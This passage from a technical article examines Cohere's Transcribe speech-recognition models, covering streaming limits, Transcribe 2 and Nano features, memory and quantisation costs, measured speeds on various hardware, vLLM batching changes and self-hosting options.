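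$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The example threshold is 0.45. A lower threshold is more likely to split one person into two speakers, while a higher one may merge two people with similar voices. This version suggests that the March architecture can label speakers within a window with suitable training, though matching speakers across windows still requires another model.

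Transcribe Arabic did not fill these gaps in July. Cohere's *transcribe arabic*, its documentation page, lists both timestamps and speaker labels as missing.

### Live streaming

Transcribe isn't suited to live captions, which have to appear while someone is still talking. Its normalisation and encoder both use the whole clip, so if the station announcer talks for 30 seconds, the model can't process the clip as intended until the announcer has finished.

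A program can approximate streaming by using a voice activity detector (VAD) to find pauses and transcribing each stretch of speech as soon as it ends. The text then arrives a phrase at a time, with longer delays when the speaker rarely pauses.

The alternative is to repeatedly transcribe all the audio received so far. If a program does this every second for 30 seconds, the encoder processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 seconds of audio, more than 15 times the length of the clip. The user sees text sooner, but earlier words may change as more audio arrives.

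### Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano

On 7 December 2026, Cohere released Transcribe 2, with 2 billion parameters, and Transcribe 2 Nano, with 450 million. Both have open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Reports describe the architecture as redesigned, but both models still combine a Fast Conformer encoder with a lightweight Transformer decoder, according to Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card. The clearest structural change is two new output heads for timestamps.

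| | Transcribe (March 2026) | Transcribe 2 | Transcribe 2 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2 billion | 450 million |
| Languages | 14 | The same 14 | The same 14 |
| Choice of language | User must name it | Automatic or named | Automatic or named |
| Word timestamps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Setting for fillers and repetitions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker labels | No | No | No |
| Word-by-word streaming | No | No | No |

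Transcribe 2 still takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, uses audio at 16,000 samples per second and averages stereo channels. It no longer requires a language tag, and its output is no longer limited to text. According to Cohere, Faisal reports that the new models outperform Transcribe Arabic, so a separate Arabic model is no longer needed.

Cohere said in its announcement that it added timestamps, language detection and the filler setting in response to user requests. Its broader aim was accuracy in everyday conditions, with different accents, changing acoustics and speakers who switch languages. Nano is for laptops, phones and services that process too much audio to run the larger model affordably on every request.

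**Timestamps.** The models return the start and end time of each word, so the two new heads probably predict these. A head is a small output layer that uses the main network's vectors for a particular task. Both heads use the same encoder pass as the transcript, so users no longer need a separate alignment model. The models can also do forced alignment on an existing transcript, so a subtitler could correct the text before computing the times.

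The timestamps have a resolution of 10 milliseconds in Hugging Face's library, the same as the spacing of the March model's spectrogram frames, but they can be wrong by more than that. Faisal reports that Cohere has formally evaluated their precision only in English, French and Dutch.

Users can let the model detect the language or specify it themselves. Local Model Watch reports high accuracy on mixed-language and dialect speech for clips of at least four seconds. A one-word answer gives the model much less speech to analyze, so specifying the language may still help with short voice commands.

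Verbatim mode keeps fillers and repetitions, and clean mode removes them. If a speaker says "um, the last, the last train to Leeds", clean mode should return "the last train to Leeds". A lawyer may need the verbatim version of a witness's answer, while someone dictating an email will usually want the clean one. The setting could also affect scores on test sets such as AMI, whose reference transcripts keep repetitions.

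**Non-speech sounds.** Local Model Watch lists hallucination rates of 0.00% for Transcribe 2 and 0.61% for Nano on HushBench, which tests models on audio without speech. These results come from Cohere. If the rate is a share of clips, zero errors in 1,000 clips would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Even so, this is a large change from the first version of Transcribe, which came with a warning about silence. Nano's higher rate suggests that a VAD may still be worthwhile with the smaller model.

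Transcribe 2 has an average error rate of 2.99% on FLEURS across all 14 languages, and Nano averages 4.51%. Handy's figures for the March model average 6.71% on the same benchmark, but Handy may have cleaned up the text differently, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

Cohere says that Transcribe 2 processes batches of audio at more than 8,700 times real time on an NVIDIA H200 processor, and Nano at more than 20,000 times. It attributes the speed to the new architecture and a "packed-frame" method of running the encoder. Clips in a batch are normally padded to the same length, so if a 5-second clip shares a batch with a 30-second one, 25 of the 60 seconds processed are padding. Packing avoids most of this padding by placing the frames of real audio next to each other.

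Transcribe 2 still works on complete audio files. Its vLLM integration offers a form of streaming over a persistent connection, but a voice activity detector first cuts the audio into segments, as in the workaround for the March model. Recordings with several speakers still need a separate diarisation model.

### Early user reports

Users began posting their own tests within a day, and Local Model Watch summarised the discussion on Hacker News. One user tested Transcribe 2 on police and fire radio against hand-labelled transcripts and got a WER of about 10%, roughly twice that of Whisper large-v3. Radio audio is noisy and full of unusual vocabulary, so this result is consistent with the leaderboard, but it shows how much the best choice of model can depend on the recordings.

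Other users had better results. One found Nano about as accurate as the full model on a MacBook Pro. Users also reported correct transcriptions of "C plus plus", which an NVIDIA Parakeet model had trouble with, and "Gödel", including the umlaut.

Another concern in the discussion was that newer recognisers may invent text that is harder to notice. A Whisper loop is obvious, but readers can easily mistake a grammatical sentence that nobody said for part of the conversation. HushBench doesn't rule this out, because it tests audio without speech, and a model could still invent words during a real conversation.

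## Running it on one's own hardware

Cohere promotes the March model for companies to run on their own machines. VentureBeat relays its claim of a "more manageable inference footprint for local GPUs" (graphics processors). The model fits on an ordinary graphics card and transcribes speech there many times faster than real time. But it runs far slower there than the leaderboard's RTFx of 525, which comes from a data-centre processor working on many clips at once.

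### How much memory the model needs

The encoder and decoder have about 2.07 billion parameters between them. Multiplying by the number of bytes per parameter gives the size of the weights, which is close to the size of the files that developers have published:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Published files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 8.3 GB | 8.3 GB |
| 16-bit | 2 | 4.1 GB | 4.14 GB |
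| 8-bit | 1 | 2.1 GB | 2.1 to 2.42 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 1.0 GB | 1.51 GB |

The smaller versions use quantisation, which stores each weight as a whole number with few bits. A common method divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.254. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the scale is 0.254/127 = 0.002. A weight of 0.0313 is stored as 16, which the program reads back as 16 × 0.002 = 0.032. With 4 bits and numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.036, and the same weight comes back as 0.036, a rounding error about seven times as large.

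The scales also take up space: a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights raises the size from 8 bits per weight to 8.5, for a total of 2.2 GB. Developers also often keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, which probably explains why the 4-bit file is 50% larger than the simple calculation gives.

A program needs working memory on top of the weights. OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, a set of converted files for another independent program, lists peak memory of 5.12 GB at 16 bits, 3.42 GB at 8 bits and 2.49 GB at 4 bits, measured on a single 11-second clip. Each figure is about 1 GB more than the size of the corresponding file.

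Consumer NVIDIA cards range from the RTX 3050 with 6 GB of memory to the RTX 5090 with 32 GB, according to the hosting company GigaGPU. The 32-bit version is too large for an 8 GB card such as the RTX 4060. The 16-bit version barely fits on a 6 GB card if other programs use little of its memory, and the 8-bit version fits comfortably.

Processing several clips at once takes more memory. The largest temporary result is probably the output of the encoder's first convolution, which has 1,501 × 64 × 256 = 24.6 million numbers for a 30-second clip, or 49 MB at 16 bits. For 64 such clips it takes 3.1 GB, which brings the total with the weights to more than 7 GB. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* reports 4.76 GiB (5.1 GB) with batches of 16 for Transcribe Arabic, which has the same architecture.

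### Measured speeds

These speeds come from seven sources, and the conditions differ so much that small gaps between rows mean little:

| Hardware | Weights | Speed (× real time) | Time for an hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB, up to 64 clips at once | – | 525 | 7 seconds |
| Unnamed GPU, 32 clips at once (Transcribe Arabic) | – | 222 | 16 seconds |
| Apple M4 Max | 4-bit | 33–80 | 0.8–1.8 minutes |
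| Apple M4 | 4-bit | 16–29 | 2.1–3.8 minutes |
| NVIDIA RTX 3080 (Japanese version) | 16-bit | 20.9 | 2.9 minutes |
| Apple M1, GPU | 8-bit | 9.1 | 6.6 minutes |
| AMD Ryzen 4750U laptop, GPU | 8-bit | 8.1 | 7.4 minutes |
| AMD Ryzen 5 7600, CPU | 8-bit | 5.3 | 11 minutes |
| AMD Ryzen 4750U laptop, CPU | 8-bit | 4.3 | 14 minutes |
| Apple M1, CPU | 8-bit | 3.1 | 19 minutes |

The A100 result comes from the leaderboard, and Cohere gives a more exact figure of 524.88. On long recordings, Srivastav and colleagues measured a lower speed, 418, on the same processor. The laptop figures come from Handy's *cohere-transcribe-03-2026*, the M1 figures from OpenASR, and the Ryzen 5 figure from OpenVoiceOS, which timed four clips.

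The RTX 3080 is the only consumer NVIDIA card in the table. *cohere-asr-ja-GGUF*, a set of compressed files for the Japanese fine-tuned version, describes its tests as informal. The tests used dialogue, a cover song and whispery ASMR recordings, so ordinary English speech could run at a different speed. Still, about 21 times real time is fast enough for most individual users, and at that speed the 55-minute earnings call would take less than three minutes.

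For dictation, the delay after the speaker stops matters more than throughput. Superwhisper's *Cohere · Runs on your machine* (2026), a test page from a dictation app maker, reports a delay of 0.45 seconds on an M4 and 0.18 seconds on an M4 Max.

### Why the data-centre figure does not carry over

The A100 was 25 times as fast as the RTX 3080, although its memory bandwidth is only 2.7 times as high (about 2,000 GB per second, compared with 760 GB for the standard RTX 3080). Batching probably explains much of the remaining gap. With 64 clips in a batch, the GPU produces 64 tokens each time it reads the decoder's weights, but someone dictating an email has only one clip and gets one token per reading.

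*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), a comparison of Arabic recognisers, measured the effect of batch size. On the same GPU and audio, Transcribe Arabic ran at 157 times real time with batches of 16 and 222 times with batches of 32.

The model can also run slowly on a data-centre chip. In vLLM's guide to running Cohere Transcribe on Huawei's Atlas A2, the March model took 47 seconds to process 100 Arabic clips, a speed of only 9.4 times real time. The clips averaged 4.4 seconds, so fixed overhead, such as handling each request, probably took up much of the time.

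The balance between encoder and decoder also changes on an ordinary processor (CPU), where the encoder probably takes most of the time. At 4.3 times real time, the AMD laptop's CPU needs about 7 seconds for a 30-second clip. To produce 100 tokens at 8 bits per weight, the decoder has to read about 13 GB, which would take about 0.3 seconds because laptop memory of that generation can supply roughly 50 GB per second. The encoder has to perform 780 billion multiply-adds, which probably account for most of the remaining time.

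Cohere's small decoder still saves time on such a machine, but the very large encoder makes the model slower than smaller ones. In the Arabic comparison, Transcribe Arabic reached 9.2 times real time on 16 CPU threads, while a 0.6-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model reached 22.6. A user without a good GPU may prefer a smaller recogniser, such as Transcribe 2 Nano.

### What quantisation costs

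OpenVoiceOS compared its 8-bit version with the original on two English and two Portuguese clips. The output was identical on two of the four, and the only differences on the others were an extra comma and a misspelled rare name.

Four clips are too few to estimate reliably how often quantisation changes a transcript. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of identical transcripts would run from about 7% to 93%. The test also counts any change as a mismatch, even an extra comma. When OpenVoiceOS quantised only the encoder, three of the four transcripts changed, more than when it quantised the decoder as well. Quantising more of the model is unlikely to preserve its output better, so the difference is probably due to chance.

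OpenASR found that quantizing the model to 8 or 4 bits didn't change WER, but it tested only one clip, an 11-second excerpt from a speech by John F. Kennedy. A short, clear recording can't show much about how quantization affects accuracy on names, accents or noisy audio.

Handy's test is much more informative because it covers all 14 languages. It compared a version with about 5 bits per weight (1.65 GB) with the 8-bit version (2.25 GB). The smaller version's error rate was higher in five languages, lower in eight and the same in French. The largest increase was in Polish, from 6.15% to 6.34%, and the largest decrease was in German, from 5.06% to 4.79%. If the smaller version were clearly worse, its error rate should have been higher in most languages.

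Handy concludes that the smaller file has "no measurable accuracy cost", but its test could miss a modest loss in any one language. A result counts as worse only if it falls outside the 8-bit version's confidence interval. In Italian, the error rate could have risen from 3.24% to 3.6%, a relative increase of 11%, and still been within that interval. The mix of rises and falls across languages is therefore better evidence for Handy's conclusion than the test result for each language.

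This comparison starts at 8 bits, so it doesn't measure any loss from going from 16 bits to 8. In Handy's earlier result for Transcribe Arabic, the two versions differed by 0.04 percentage points, which suggests that this loss is also small.

The evidence on the quality of 4-bit versions is mixed. In the Japanese tests, the developer rated the 16-bit and 8-bit versions 5 out of 5 for quality, the 5-bit version 4 and the 4-bit version 3. These ratings are one person's impressions, but the tests included songs and whispering, which are harder than read sentences, and rounding errors may matter more when the audio is unclear. Superwhisper uses a 4-bit version and acknowledges a small loss of accuracy. It measured a WER of 2.2% on LibriSpeech other, close to the leaderboard's 2.37% for the original, although the two tests may have used different clips and scoring rules.

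Quantisation saves memory more reliably than it saves time. On the RTX 3080, the 16-bit version was the fastest, at 20.9 times real time, compared with 15.4 at 8 bits and 16.7 at 4 bits. On the M1's CPU, the 8-bit version was also slower than the 16-bit one. The program has to convert compressed weights back before using them, and this can take more time than reading less data saves. On the Ryzen 5, however, the 8-bit version was faster than the 32-bit one, at 5.3 times real time compared with 3.3.

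OpenASR defaults to 8 bits, which is a sensible starting point for most users. Someone with a 6 GB card could try 16 bits for difficult audio. Using 4 bits makes most sense when memory is very limited.

### How Cohere changed the vLLM server

A company that transcribes calls for many users needs a server that can handle clips of different lengths arriving at different times. vLLM, which is mainly a server for language models, already used continuous batching, so a new request could replace a finished one without waiting for the rest of the batch. But it padded all encoder inputs to a fixed length, so short clips took as much computation as long ones.

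Cohere contributed changes that handle clips of different lengths more efficiently:

1. The scheduler runs encoder requests of different lengths at the same time, without treating each one as a full-length clip.
2. The software adds only enough padding to make the clips in a batch equally long. vLLM's *cohere asr*, the source code for this step, pads each waveform with zeros to the length of the longest one.
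3. After the encoder has run, the software removes the padded positions and joins the remaining vectors end to end in one packed sequence.
4. The decoder uses a record of where each clip starts and ends, so that each transcript draws only on its own audio.

Take a batch with one 5-second clip and one 30-second clip. The encoder shortens them to 63 and 376 positions. If the old fixed length were 35 seconds, the methods would compare as follows:

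| Method | Audio length processed | Padding | Encoder positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad both to 35 seconds | 70 seconds | 50% | 876 |
| Pad to the longer clip | 60 seconds | 42% | 752 |
| Pack without padding | 35 seconds | 0% | 439 |

Cohere's version uses the second method for the encoder and the third for the decoder. The packed sequence has 439 vectors, with the first clip at positions 1 to 63 and the second at positions 64 to 439. The decoder therefore avoids computing and storing keys and values for 313 empty positions.

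The encoder still processes those 313 positions at 1.89 billion multiply-adds each, wasting about 590 billion, or three-quarters of the work needed for the 30-second clip itself. A server can reduce this waste by grouping clips of similar length, as the Arabic comparison did in its speed tests. Transcribe 2 reduces it further by packing the encoder's input as well.

Cohere reports that its changes increase throughput by up to two times. The gain depends on the length of the recordings. In this example, the encoder processes only 14% fewer positions than with fixed padding. With ten 5-second clips, it would process 630 instead of 4,380, or 86% fewer. A voice assistant that handles many short commands should therefore benefit more than a service that transcribes long meetings, where nearly all pieces are between 30 and 35 seconds long.

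### Self-hosting or Cohere's services

Cohere's free online service (an API, which other programs can call) and its dedicated instances, sold as Model Vault, compare with self-hosting as follows:

| | Own hardware | Free API | Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the audio goes | Stays on the user's machines | Cohere's service | A dedicated private cloud instance |
| Cost | Hardware, electricity and staff time | Free | Per instance and hour, with discounts for longer contracts |
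| Limits | Set by the hardware | Rate limits; files up to 25 MB | No rate limits |
| Effort | Highest | Lowest | Low, but requires a contract |

Cohere intends the free API for experiments. Uncompressed audio with 16,000 16-bit samples per second takes up 32,000 bytes per second, so 25 MB holds about 13 minutes. The 55-minute earnings call would take up 106 MB, so the user would have to compress or split it first.

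Model Vault's hourly price makes the cost per recording depend on how busy the instance is. If an instance costs P per hour, runs at R times real time and is busy for a fraction u of the time, then

$$\text{cost per hour of audio} = \frac{P}{R\,u}$$

If P is $4 and R is 200, an instance that is always busy costs 2 cents per hour of audio, while one that is busy 1% of the time costs $2. These prices are only an illustration, since Cohere asks customers to contact its sales team for pricing. The same formula applies to a rented GPU that a company runs itself.

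Self-hosting makes the most sense for people who already own suitable hardware or can't send recordings elsewhere. A hospital or law firm may have strict rules about where its recordings go, and if it processes them locally, it doesn't have to trust another company with the audio. But it then has to secure the machine, update the software and add a voice detector itself. The free API is much easier for a small number of recordings that aren't confidential.

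### Apps and the browser version

Superwhisper, a Toronto dictation company, added Transcribe to its app in July 2026. According to the BetaKit news article *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI* (2026), the model can run on users' own laptops or phones, so their speech doesn't have to go to a foreign-owned cloud. Superwhisper planned to make Transcribe its standard local model, replacing NVIDIA's Parakeet. Nico DiPlacido, the company's head of go-to-market, cited the model's low error rate for its size and its ability to run on consumer hardware.

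Handy offers the model for desktop dictation, as does hyprwhspr on Linux. Cohere also lists Whisper Memos for iPhones and Whisperian for Android, but doesn't say whether these apps run the model on the phone itself.

The browser demo uses transformers.js, a library for running models inside a web page, and WebGPU, which gives the page access to the computer's graphics processor. The model runs on the user's machine, and the user doesn't have to install Python or set up a server. The browser first has to download the weights, which would be about 1.5 GB for a 4-bit file the size of OpenASR's.
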